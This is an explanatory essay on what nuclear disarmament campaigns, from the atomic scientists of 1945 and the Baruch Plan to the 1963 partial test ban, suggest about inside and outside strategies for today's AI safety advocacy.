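# Lessons from nuclear disarmament movements for AI safety strategy

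## The bomb, its opponents and today's AI campaigners

Nuclear disarmament movements are campaigns to limit, reduce or abolish nuclear weapons. They began in 1945 among scientists who had helped build the first atomic bombs. Over the next four decades they grew to include government advisers, doctors, churches, charitable foundations and, at their peaks, crowds in the hundreds of thousands. A separate movement opposed nuclear power stations. AI safety is a much younger cause. Its supporters fear that artificial intelligence more capable than people could escape human control, and they want companies and governments to act before anyone builds it. Supporters and critics now both use nuclear history to argue about tactics, with supporters often citing treaties on nuclear weapons and critics citing the campaign against nuclear power.

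### What the weapons do, and why rivals limit them

A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split more nuclei, and within about a millionth of a second this chain reaction releases as much energy as thousands of tonnes of ordinary explosive. The United States dropped two such bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. They killed more than 100,000 people, according to *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, a timeline by Masters and Baumgartner for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, when most American intelligence assessments still put a Soviet bomb at least three years away.

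A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to force light hydrogen nuclei to fuse into heavier ones, which releases far more energy than the fission explosion alone. The first American device, tested in 1952, was hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. In 1954, scientists badly misjudged the power of another American test, Castle Bravo, and its fallout (radioactive debris carried by the wind) harmed many inhabitants of the Marshall Islands.

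Early nuclear bombs travelled by aircraft, which took hours to arrive and which defenders could shoot down. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent in about half an hour. No country has yet built a defence that could stop a large attack by such missiles. Governments have instead relied on deterrence, preventing an attack by being able to retaliate. Deterrence requires that enough of a country's weapons survive a surprise attack to strike back, and by the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after such an attack.

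Two states that aim nuclear weapons at each other can both gain from limits even if they don't trust each other. If a state knows the location of an enemy silo holding a ten-warhead missile, it can destroy all ten warheads with one or two of its own by firing first. When both sides have such missiles, each has a reason to launch early in a crisis, if only because it suspects that the other will. Banning the missiles removes that reason. Washington and Moscow agreed to such a ban in START II, a 1993 treaty that never took effect, according to a summary by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours arms control agreements. Missile interceptors can create a similar danger, since a country that has them might hope to strike first and shoot down the few missiles fired in return.

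Another reason to limit weapons is to save money. If each side responds to the other's new missiles by building more of its own, both spend more and neither becomes safer. Specialists aim for strategic stability, in which neither side gains by striking first (crisis stability) or by building more weapons (arms race stability).

Each side would still do best by cheating while the other complied, so an agreement needs verification, a way for each side to check on the other. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how this worked under the last big American-Russian treaty. Each party could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, its inspectors picked one missile and counted the re-entry vehicles, each of which holds a single warhead. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect design secrets, as long as inspectors could still count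 them.

### Two goals and two routes

Arms control means agreed limits that leave both sides armed but make war less likely or less destructive. New START, for example, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, still enough for either to ruin the other. Abolition means eliminating nuclear weapons completely, mainly through the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Arms controllers generally try to make deterrence safer, whereas the prohibition treaty's members condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" at a conference that closed in New York on 4 December 2026 (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026).

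AI policy has rough equivalents of both arms control and abolition. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 resembles arms control because it lets companies keep building if they comply with its requirements, which include transparency and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The campaigners described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* are closest to abolitionists. They want an immediate halt to all work on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. The comparison is loose because these campaigners ask companies not to build something, whereas nuclear abolitionists ask governments to give up weapons they already own and plan around.

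Campaigners also differ in their methods. An inside strategy seeks influence through expertise, advice, employment or private access to decision-makers. The physicists who advised American presidents on nuclear testing used this strategy, as does a safety researcher who takes a job at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general-purpose models). An outside strategy applies public pressure through means such as protests, petitions, ballots and the media. In the autumn of 1982, American campaigners put a proposal to freeze the arms race on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how the activist Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025. A campaign's strategy does not determine how radical its goal is. The freeze campaign used public pressure to seek a measure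 that would have left both superpowers heavily armed.

### Three waves of protest

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote the standard history of the nuclear disarmament movement, divides its Cold War activity into three waves. His *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (2009) starts with the late 1940s, when atomic scientists, pacifists, supporters of world government and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spread alarm about the new weapon. The scientists founded two institutions that still exist, the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Officials were interested in controlling the bomb until the growing Cold War led them to conclude that restraint was impractical.

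Fallout from nuclear tests prompted the next wave of protest. The Castle Bravo test made fallout an international issue in 1954, and in the late 1950s and early 1960s new organisations formed to demand an end to testing. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) came first, and Women Strike for Peace followed in 1961. Albert Schweitzer, Bertrand Russell and the chemist Linus Pauling supported the cause. In 1958 alone, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded more than a hundred devices. The three governments then paused testing for several years, and in 1963, after tests had resumed, they signed a treaty banning all but underground explosions.

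The last wave came in the late 1970s and early 1980s, as the arms race revived and officials talked loosely about fighting a nuclear war. In the United States it centred on the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which 80 per cent of the public supported in some polls. In Western Europe it opposed new American missiles. Ronald Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms treaty his predecessors negotiated, yet in 1987 he signed one that eliminated a class of missiles.

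Wittner gives the protesters much of the credit for these results, and IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) likewise traces the 1963 ban to protest. Neither source is neutral. IPPNW is an international doctors' group that campaigns for abolition, and Wittner's article ends by urging readers to join a disarmament organisation. Masters and Baumgartner cover the same years mostly through the decisions of leaders. They say the test ban reflected public concern about fallout, but also that it came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. For the 1987 treaty, they identify the turning point as Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to stop tying it to Reagan's missile defence programme. Both accounts could be true. Choosing between them would require knowing what the same leaders would have done without the protests.

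### What became of the treaties

| Treaty | Date | Main provision | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them; all parties agree to pursue disarmament | Yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Limited defences against long-range missiles | No; the United States withdrew in 2002 |
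| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Capped missile silos and submarine launch tubes | No; expired in 1977 |
| SALT II | 1979 | Would have capped long-range missile launchers and bombers | No; never took effect |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | No; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | Cut each side to 6,000 deployed long-range warheads | No; expired in 2009 |
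| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Would ban every nuclear explosion | No; never took effect |
| New START | 2010 | Capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads | No; expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | Bans making, holding or using nuclear weapons | Yes, since 2021 |

Every agreement discussed here that capped or cut American and Russian arsenals has lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. In September 2025 it offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States did not respond. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that their statement contained no steps towards limits. China has little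 reason to want limits. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) put its stockpile at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Still, those two countries each had over ten thousand warheads deployed in 1990, and the reductions have so far held even though the treaties that required them have lapsed.

The surviving treaties are the ones open to many countries, and their strength varies. The NPT has 190 parties, though Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). In *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026), the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki counts 75 parties to the prohibition treaty as of September. None of them has nuclear weapons.

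The comprehensive test ban treaty has no legal force because several states whose ratification it needs have withheld it. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) lists the United States, Russia and China among them; Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. IPPNW nevertheless says the treaty works, since all its signatories comply. That is disputed. Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, and late in 2025 the United States and Russia each threatened to resume tests. Still, a campaign can evidently win decades of restraint without a treaty in force, and it can also win a treaty that a later government leaves.

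### AI safety, inside and outside

For about a decade, AI safety advocates worked mostly through elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging these institutions to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, and that the money created a pipeline of people into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the American government. Transformer credits this "inside game" with some successes. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced transparency rules for AI developers, Britain set up an AI Security Institute that hired from leading laboratories to test their models, and advocates working within regulatory bodies got some of their requirements into the EU's AI Act. Inside the companies, safety researchers won substantial computing power for their work. Much of this proved fragile.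 Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to dilute and delay its Act. Some also worry that companies use their safety staff for show while they race ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies".

AI campaigners turned to the public in 2025 and 2026. A handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. ControlAI, a British non-profit, began paying YouTube creators. One collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on the group's own channel drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. Another campaign's name, Freeze AI, echoes the nuclear freeze. Street protests have grown from a very low base. About two dozen people attended a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco in September 2026 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI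 Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). PauseAI, which wants a formal moratorium on advanced systems, drew around 1,000 people to a London rally on 21 November (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*), although Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports only hundreds. On 5 December the climate group Extinction Rebellion and an ally, Pull The Plug UK, brought hundreds more to central London, partly to oppose new data centres. By comparison, a single demonstration in Bonn in June 1982 drew about 150,000 people, according to Masters and Baumgartner.

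### What to ask of each campaign

The same five questions apply to every campaign in the nuclear record, and AI campaigners are already arguing over most of them.

Wittner thinks the nuclear disarmament movement was strongest when its many organisations shared one simple aim, first an end to testing and later a freeze. AI's critics do not yet share such an aim. Transformer found little to connect Hollywood writers on strike over AI clauses, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence.

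We can judge disarmament movements by which policies they changed and whether those changes lasted. A signed treaty alone is a poor measure of success, given how few of the treaties remain in force.

The campaign's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This is by far the hardest of the five to determine, because the protests, the crises and the changes of leadership tended to coincide.

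The writer Anton Leicht argues that people with crude or unworkable proposals would take over a popular AI safety movement, which would then discredit serious organisations by association. Cathy Rogers, of the research group Social Change Lab, replies that many experts underrate the public's ability to follow a complex subject, though she finds the fear of political polarisation more reasonable. An OpenAI executive has already blamed the rhetoric of AI "doomers" for a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

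The lessons for people who want to influence AI depend partly on how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds, since a stolen AI model is far easier to copy than a warhead. They also depend on the answers to the other four questions, which differ considerably between campaigns.

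## The atomic scientists' campaigns of 1939 to 1946

The scientists who tried to restrain the atomic bomb in 1945 had helped start the programme that built it. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Hitler would get a bomb first, and in the summer of 1939 he helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. Einstein warned that "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

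### Did the warning start the race?

Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium. The government's first outlay was $6,000, in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history (Gosling, 2010).

Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum calls it vital. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, argues that the Americans might well have built the bomb at about the same time without the letter. By early 1941 Roosevelt's committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to come soon. The MAUD Committee, a British group, changed American minds that summer, and Gosling treats its report as the turning point. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that it could be ready in about two years. Vannevar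 Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took these findings to Roosevelt in October, and the full-scale Manhattan Project followed in 1942.

Even so, this account mostly shifts responsibility from one group of worried physicists to another. The British estimates built on calculations by Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, who were also refugees. The fear of a German bomb also turned out to be mistaken. German scientists made little progress toward a weapon during the war, but the Allies did not learn this until 1944. Einstein later called the letter "the greatest mistake" of his life, according to the notes in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

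Critics accuse AI safety campaigners of making the same mistake. *Lessons from the Failed Strategies of AI Movements*, an unsigned set of notes on an online essay, describes the charge that campaigners who convince Western governments that superintelligent AI is achievable and extremely powerful may push them into an arms race. The notes give no example of a government that reacted this way. The evidence about companies is better. In 2023 Sam Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

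The reply is that technology tends to advance regardless of what campaigners say, so what matters is whether they use the attention to push for safety measures. The American physicist Ernest Lawrence made a similar point after the war, writing that if the Germans had kept their discovery of fission secret, Americans would have made it themselves within weeks.

The nuclear record suggests that some warnings encourage a race much more than others. Einstein's general warning led to a committee and $6,000 in funding. The British report, which gave a specific plan with a quantity of uranium and a date, led to the Manhattan Project. The attack on Hiroshima then prompted Stalin to speed up his own programme and Britain to restart one. By this reasoning, a company that demonstrates a new AI capability probably does more to start a race than a campaigner who describes its dangers. But a campaigner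 who tells ministers that superintelligence is only a few years away also tells them that it can be built.

### Advice from inside the Manhattan Project

Before the bomb existed, some physicists were already worried about a post-war arms race. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on international control. This went badly, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the period for lessons about AI. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impact, but he had mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

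Germany surrendered in May 1945, which removed the original reason for the bomb. Joseph Rotblat had already left the Los Alamos laboratory, but almost everyone else kept working. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, briefed his staff the next day, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Seven of them, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, finished a reply by 11 June. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

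Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to the world before using it on a city. Their case was mainly strategic. Other countries could have bombs within ten years, so American security would depend on an international agreement, and a surprise attack would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. They wanted officials to treat using the bomb as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman, 2005).

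The report reached Washington on 12 June. Four days later the Interim Committee's scientific advisers, Compton, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, took the opposite view. The Science Panel (1945) cited an obligation to save American lives and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. It did recommend telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. The new president, Harry Truman, did not fully follow this recommendation. On 24 July he told Stalin, whose spies had been reporting on the project for years, only that the United States had a new and powerful weapon.

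Szilard then tried to reach Truman directly. In July, 70 scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed his petition, which asked the president not to use atomic bombs unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went up through the army, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held it until 1 August. Truman probably never saw it. The Allies did publish terms on 26 July, and Japan rejected them, but the terms left unclear what would happen to the emperor, an issue that mattered greatly to Japan's leaders.

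Both appeals came after the Interim Committee had made its decision. The scientists also disagreed among themselves, so officials could listen to the experts who shared their views. Groves controlled access to information, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that he won arguments by pointing to his opponents' ignorance of secret information. Safety researchers at AI companies are in a similar position, since their employers decide what they may see and publish.

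The Common Dreams opinion piece *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence. During the war, they had much more influence when they offered the government a weapon than when they urged restraint.

### The fight for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could campaign in public. Their first target was the May-Johnson bill, which Truman backed in October 1945. It would have created a powerful atomic commission with a strong military presence, and anyone who broke its security rules would have faced ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Bush and Groves testified for it, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found it acceptable, but many ordinary scientists at Chicago and at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, objected. About thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby, give interviews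 and speak on the radio. Their local groups formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists.

This opposition slowed the bill, a senator then held it up with a procedural manoeuvre, and Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. The bill survived a spy scandal in February 1946 that revived public support for military control. Groves may have leaked the story to the press. Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August, and a commission of five civilians took over from the army at the start of 1947.

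Of the scientists' campaigns in these years, this one is the most likely to have changed the outcome. President Truman had wanted the first bill passed quickly, and the army and the most eminent physicists had also accepted it. It would probably have become law without organised opposition.

The scientists won a change in who ran the nuclear programme, but the Act set no limit on the number of weapons, which grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The Act also made nearly all information about nuclear weapons secret by default, ended most co-operation with Britain and allowed the death penalty for passing secrets with intent to injure the United States. In 1948 a congressional committee denounced Edward Condon, a physicist who had advised McMahon, as one of the weakest links in atomic security. An AI regulator could likewise give officials more authority over the technology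 without slowing its development.

The successful campaign for civilian control also drew scientists' attention away from international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, judged that in 1946 American scientists put "far more energy and thought" into civilian control than into studying their government's international plans.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

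Those plans were far more radical than the McMahon Act. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer taught its consultants the physics and drafted much of their proposal.

Acheson's committee started from the problem that nuclear power and nuclear weapons use the same raw materials and many of the same processes. If each country owned its own mines and plants, inspectors would have to work out how the country intended to use them, and the committee did not think inspection alone could provide security. It therefore proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work. The committee stressed in its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) that this would leave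 national and private research as free as possible.

Under the plan, the authority would mine and refine uranium, run the plants that could make bomb material and supply countries with fuel for their power stations. A government that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever it said the mine was for, so other countries would get an early warning. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain too large a lead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. The United States would hand over first its information, then its facilities and finally its bombs.

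The plan had a technical flaw. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, which would make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical, and it never worked. The committee also said nothing about punishing violators. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it relied on openness and Soviet co-operation.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. His plan would return mining and refining to private industry, under the authority's supervision, and begin with a survey of Soviet resources. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no Security Council veto to block it. "We are here to make a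 choice between the quick and the dead," he said when he introduced the plan on 14 June 1946 (Williams, 2005).

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the steps in the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. Neither side gave way. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. On 31 December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and no plan could work without Soviet agreement.

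### Why Moscow refused

Critics at the time blamed Baruch's terms. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that the Americans wanted it to give up both before they decided whether to go on negotiating. Wallace also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided.

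Some historians doubt that Washington wanted an agreement. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb (it took four), and many officials saw little reason to give up such a long lead. Baruch's team preferred no deal to one that required larger concessions. By mid-1946 the administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating largely for propaganda.

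Better terms would probably not have persuaded Stalin, though. After August 1945 he was determined to build a Soviet bomb, and he opposed foreign inspections. His officials expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Inspections posed another problem, which no change of leader would have removed. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the plan faced so many obstacles that only radically different circumstances, such as a less ambitious Soviet Union or two equally armed powers, could have saved it. They admit that they know much less about Soviet thinking than American, but their argument holds up well, because even a more generous plan than Baruch's would have faced Stalin's ambitions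 and his fear of inspectors.

Once the talks had failed, some Americans wanted to impose the plan by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Even Bertrand Russell, later a leading opponent of nuclear testing, had argued for threatening war.

### A Baruch Plan for AI

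Several AI campaigners want to try something similar, and one group calls itself the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) presents the original plan as a lost chance to avoid decades of nuclear near misses. ControlAI wants an international body with ambitious powers to stop dangerous AI systems from spreading. To build trust, countries would begin with measures such as shared technical standards and outside audits. They would also share in the benefits of safe AI, which would give each a reason to stay in. The proposal takes account of some of Baruch's mistakes, but ControlAI makes his plan sound much more achievable than it was.

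Zaidi and Dafoe are more cautious. They find it amazing that international control got as far as it did, since influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up. A frightening technology can evidently lead people to take radical proposals seriously, which is a reason to have detailed ones ready. But many of the powerful officials who supported international control did so weakly or cynically, and dropped it when relations with Moscow worsened. Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts to learn politics and find allies. They also suggest looking for officials who are about to leave office. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his case for a deal with Moscow just before he retired in September 1945.

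Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single body with a monopoly on the technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took roughly this approach, using partial measures to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The later nuclear record favours this view, since the agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have both lasted for decades, though whether anyone could verify such measures for AI is a separate question. Neither prevented the arms race between the superpowers, which the scientists of 1945 had most wanted to stop.

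## The movement against nuclear testing and the 1963 test ban

After the Baruch Plan failed, the first wave of protest faded and the arms race continued with little public opposition. That changed on 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion equalled 15 million tonnes of TNT (15 megatons), more than double what scientists had predicted. Radioactive debris spread over more than 11,000 square kilometres. It reached people on Rongelap and Utirik atolls and fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose crew became ill. One died that September.

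### How fallout became a household worry

Fallout from nuclear tests was already reaching people, whether or not a nuclear war ever happened. Parents worried most about strontium-90, which the body treats much like calcium. It settled on grass that cows ate, and children who drank the cows' milk absorbed some of the strontium into their bones and teeth. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers ran the Baby Tooth Survey, which collected children's milk teeth and confirmed that strontium-90 was building up in them.

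American support for a test ban rose from 20 per cent in 1954 to 63 per cent in 1957. The survey began in late 1958, so it can't have caused that rise, but it gave campaigners evidence that any parent could understand.

Scientists and officials disagreed about how dangerous the tests were. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, said that the doses Americans received were fairly harmless. Teller also wanted more tests to develop "clean" bombs without fallout. In 1958 the Soviet weapons designer Andrei Sakharov calculated that even a clean one-megaton bomb would cause 6,600 deaths over 8,000 years, because any explosion in the air creates radioactive carbon. His figure assumed a future world population of 30 billion, so the risk to any one person was tiny.

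The campaign against nuclear testing drew on scientists' expertise. Linus Pauling's petition gathered the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries, including 219 in the Soviet Union. SANE, founded in 1957, had about 25,000 members a year later. Women Strike for Peace began with a one-day strike on 1 November 1961. Organisers said 50,000 women in 60 cities took part.

### From protest to negotiations

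Weeks after Castle Bravo, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. President Dwight Eisenhower's National Security Council dismissed the idea as impractical. Eisenhower saw the damage to America's reputation, complaining that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But for the next four years he refused to consider a test ban except as part of a wider disarmament deal. In 1957, for example, he would accept a two-year pause only if the Soviet Union also agreed to limit production of bomb material.

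According to the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as "Atoms for Peace", a proposal on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. American and foreign protest together convinced his administration that talks would have to give top priority to ending nuclear tests, ahead of the proposals he liked better.

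The movement against testing had help from inside the government. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Eisenhower created a science advisory committee, which broke the Atomic Energy Commission's near-monopoly on nuclear advice. In the spring of 1958, the new advisers told him that a system for detecting underground tests was feasible. Eisenhower then offered technical talks on a stand-alone test ban, saying privately that further resistance would leave the United States in "moral isolation". Protest had made it harder for him to refuse a ban, and the advisers gave him reason to think he could safely agree to one.

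### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An explosion in the air releases radioactive debris that other countries can collect far away. An underground explosion can trap its debris, leaving mainly vibrations in the ground. Seismographs detect these vibrations, but a small explosion can look much like a small earthquake.

In July and August 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to design a detection system. The Americans wanted 650 monitoring posts and the Soviets 100 to 110. With British help they settled on 160 to 170 posts on land and ten at sea, which they expected to detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (5,000 tonnes of TNT). They announced that a workable system was technically feasible. Their full report, which attracted much less attention than the announcement, left open who would run the posts and when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious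 tremor.

The agreement soon broke down. Data from American underground tests suggested that the system would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, which is more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans had falsified the data. Then researchers working at Teller's request found a way to cheat, known as decoupling. NNSA (2026), the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, explains that a tester sets off the device inside a large underground chamber, so that much less of the shock wave reaches the sensors. In theory, a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton explosion. Teller opposed a ban and so had a reason to look for such a loophole, but Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, largely confirmed the result.

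The Americans concluded that they needed inspectors on Soviet soil. They asked for about 20 visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three, saying that any more would amount to espionage. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their request to seven. Khrushchev stayed at three and withdrew the offer in April.

A ban limited to the air, the sea and space avoided the problem, since each country could check on the others with its own instruments. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it as a "dishonest deal". The Soviet Union had reason to be wary, because the Americans would find it much easier to go on testing underground. By 1962 the United States had carried out 89 underground tests and the Soviet Union two.

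### The moratorium and its collapse

The three nuclear powers had meanwhile stopped testing without a treaty. Their moratorium began in the autumn of 1958, after they rushed to finish the tests they had planned. The United States carried out at least 54 that September and October. The moratorium had no inspections or penalties. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by it, though the country did not yet resume testing. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. That May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and a summit that might have produced a treaty collapsed.

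The Soviet Union announced in August 1961 that it would test again. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, with a yield of about 50 megatons. President John F. Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962.

Bethe led a study of the Soviet tests that concluded that Soviet weapons laboratories had probably worked at full capacity throughout the moratorium. American laboratories had been much less active. By January 1962 Bethe, who had done as much as anyone to make a test ban look feasible, was calling it "no longer a desirable goal".

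### Ten days in Moscow

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to reduce tensions. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, became an unofficial messenger between them. He spent four hours with Khrushchev that December and returned in the spring to assure him that Kennedy still wanted a treaty. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere. Khrushchev proposed a partial ban on 2 July. Formal talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators agreed on a text ten days later.

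Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, which they called safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, continued weapons research, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better equipment for detecting foreign tests. SANE, Women Strike for Peace, trade unions and churches lobbied for the treaty, and more than 60 per cent of Americans supported it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

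Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later said public campaigning was a primary reason Kennedy pursued a ban. Arthur Dean, one of Kennedy's negotiators, thought opposition to atmospheric tests was so strong that the United States would have had to stop them within four years even without a treaty. Their accounts are good evidence because both men worked on the policy.

Most Americans had wanted a ban since 1957, six years before they got one. Protest did not stop either superpower from resuming tests in 1961 and 1962. Knopf found that protesters had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began, though they could help again when a treaty needed ratifying. Leaders also had their own reasons to want a treaty. Kennedy feared there could be ten nuclear-armed states by 1970, and Khrushchev was worried about France, China and a possible West German bomb. The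 Cuban missile crisis probably explains why the treaty came in 1963. But without the campaign against fallout, the two governments might well have negotiated about something other than testing.

### What the partial ban left alone

Radioactive material in the atmosphere fell markedly after the treaty, even though France kept testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty succeeded as a health measure but did much less to slow the arms race. IPPNW points out that every nuclear weapons state went on testing underground to develop new weapons. Most of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 were underground, and the safeguards committed Kennedy's government to continuing underground tests.

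The movement also shrank. Once fallout was no longer a problem, many supporters lost their most personal reason to campaign, and the Vietnam War soon drew activists away. Mass protest against nuclear weapons did not return on a similar scale until the late 1970s.

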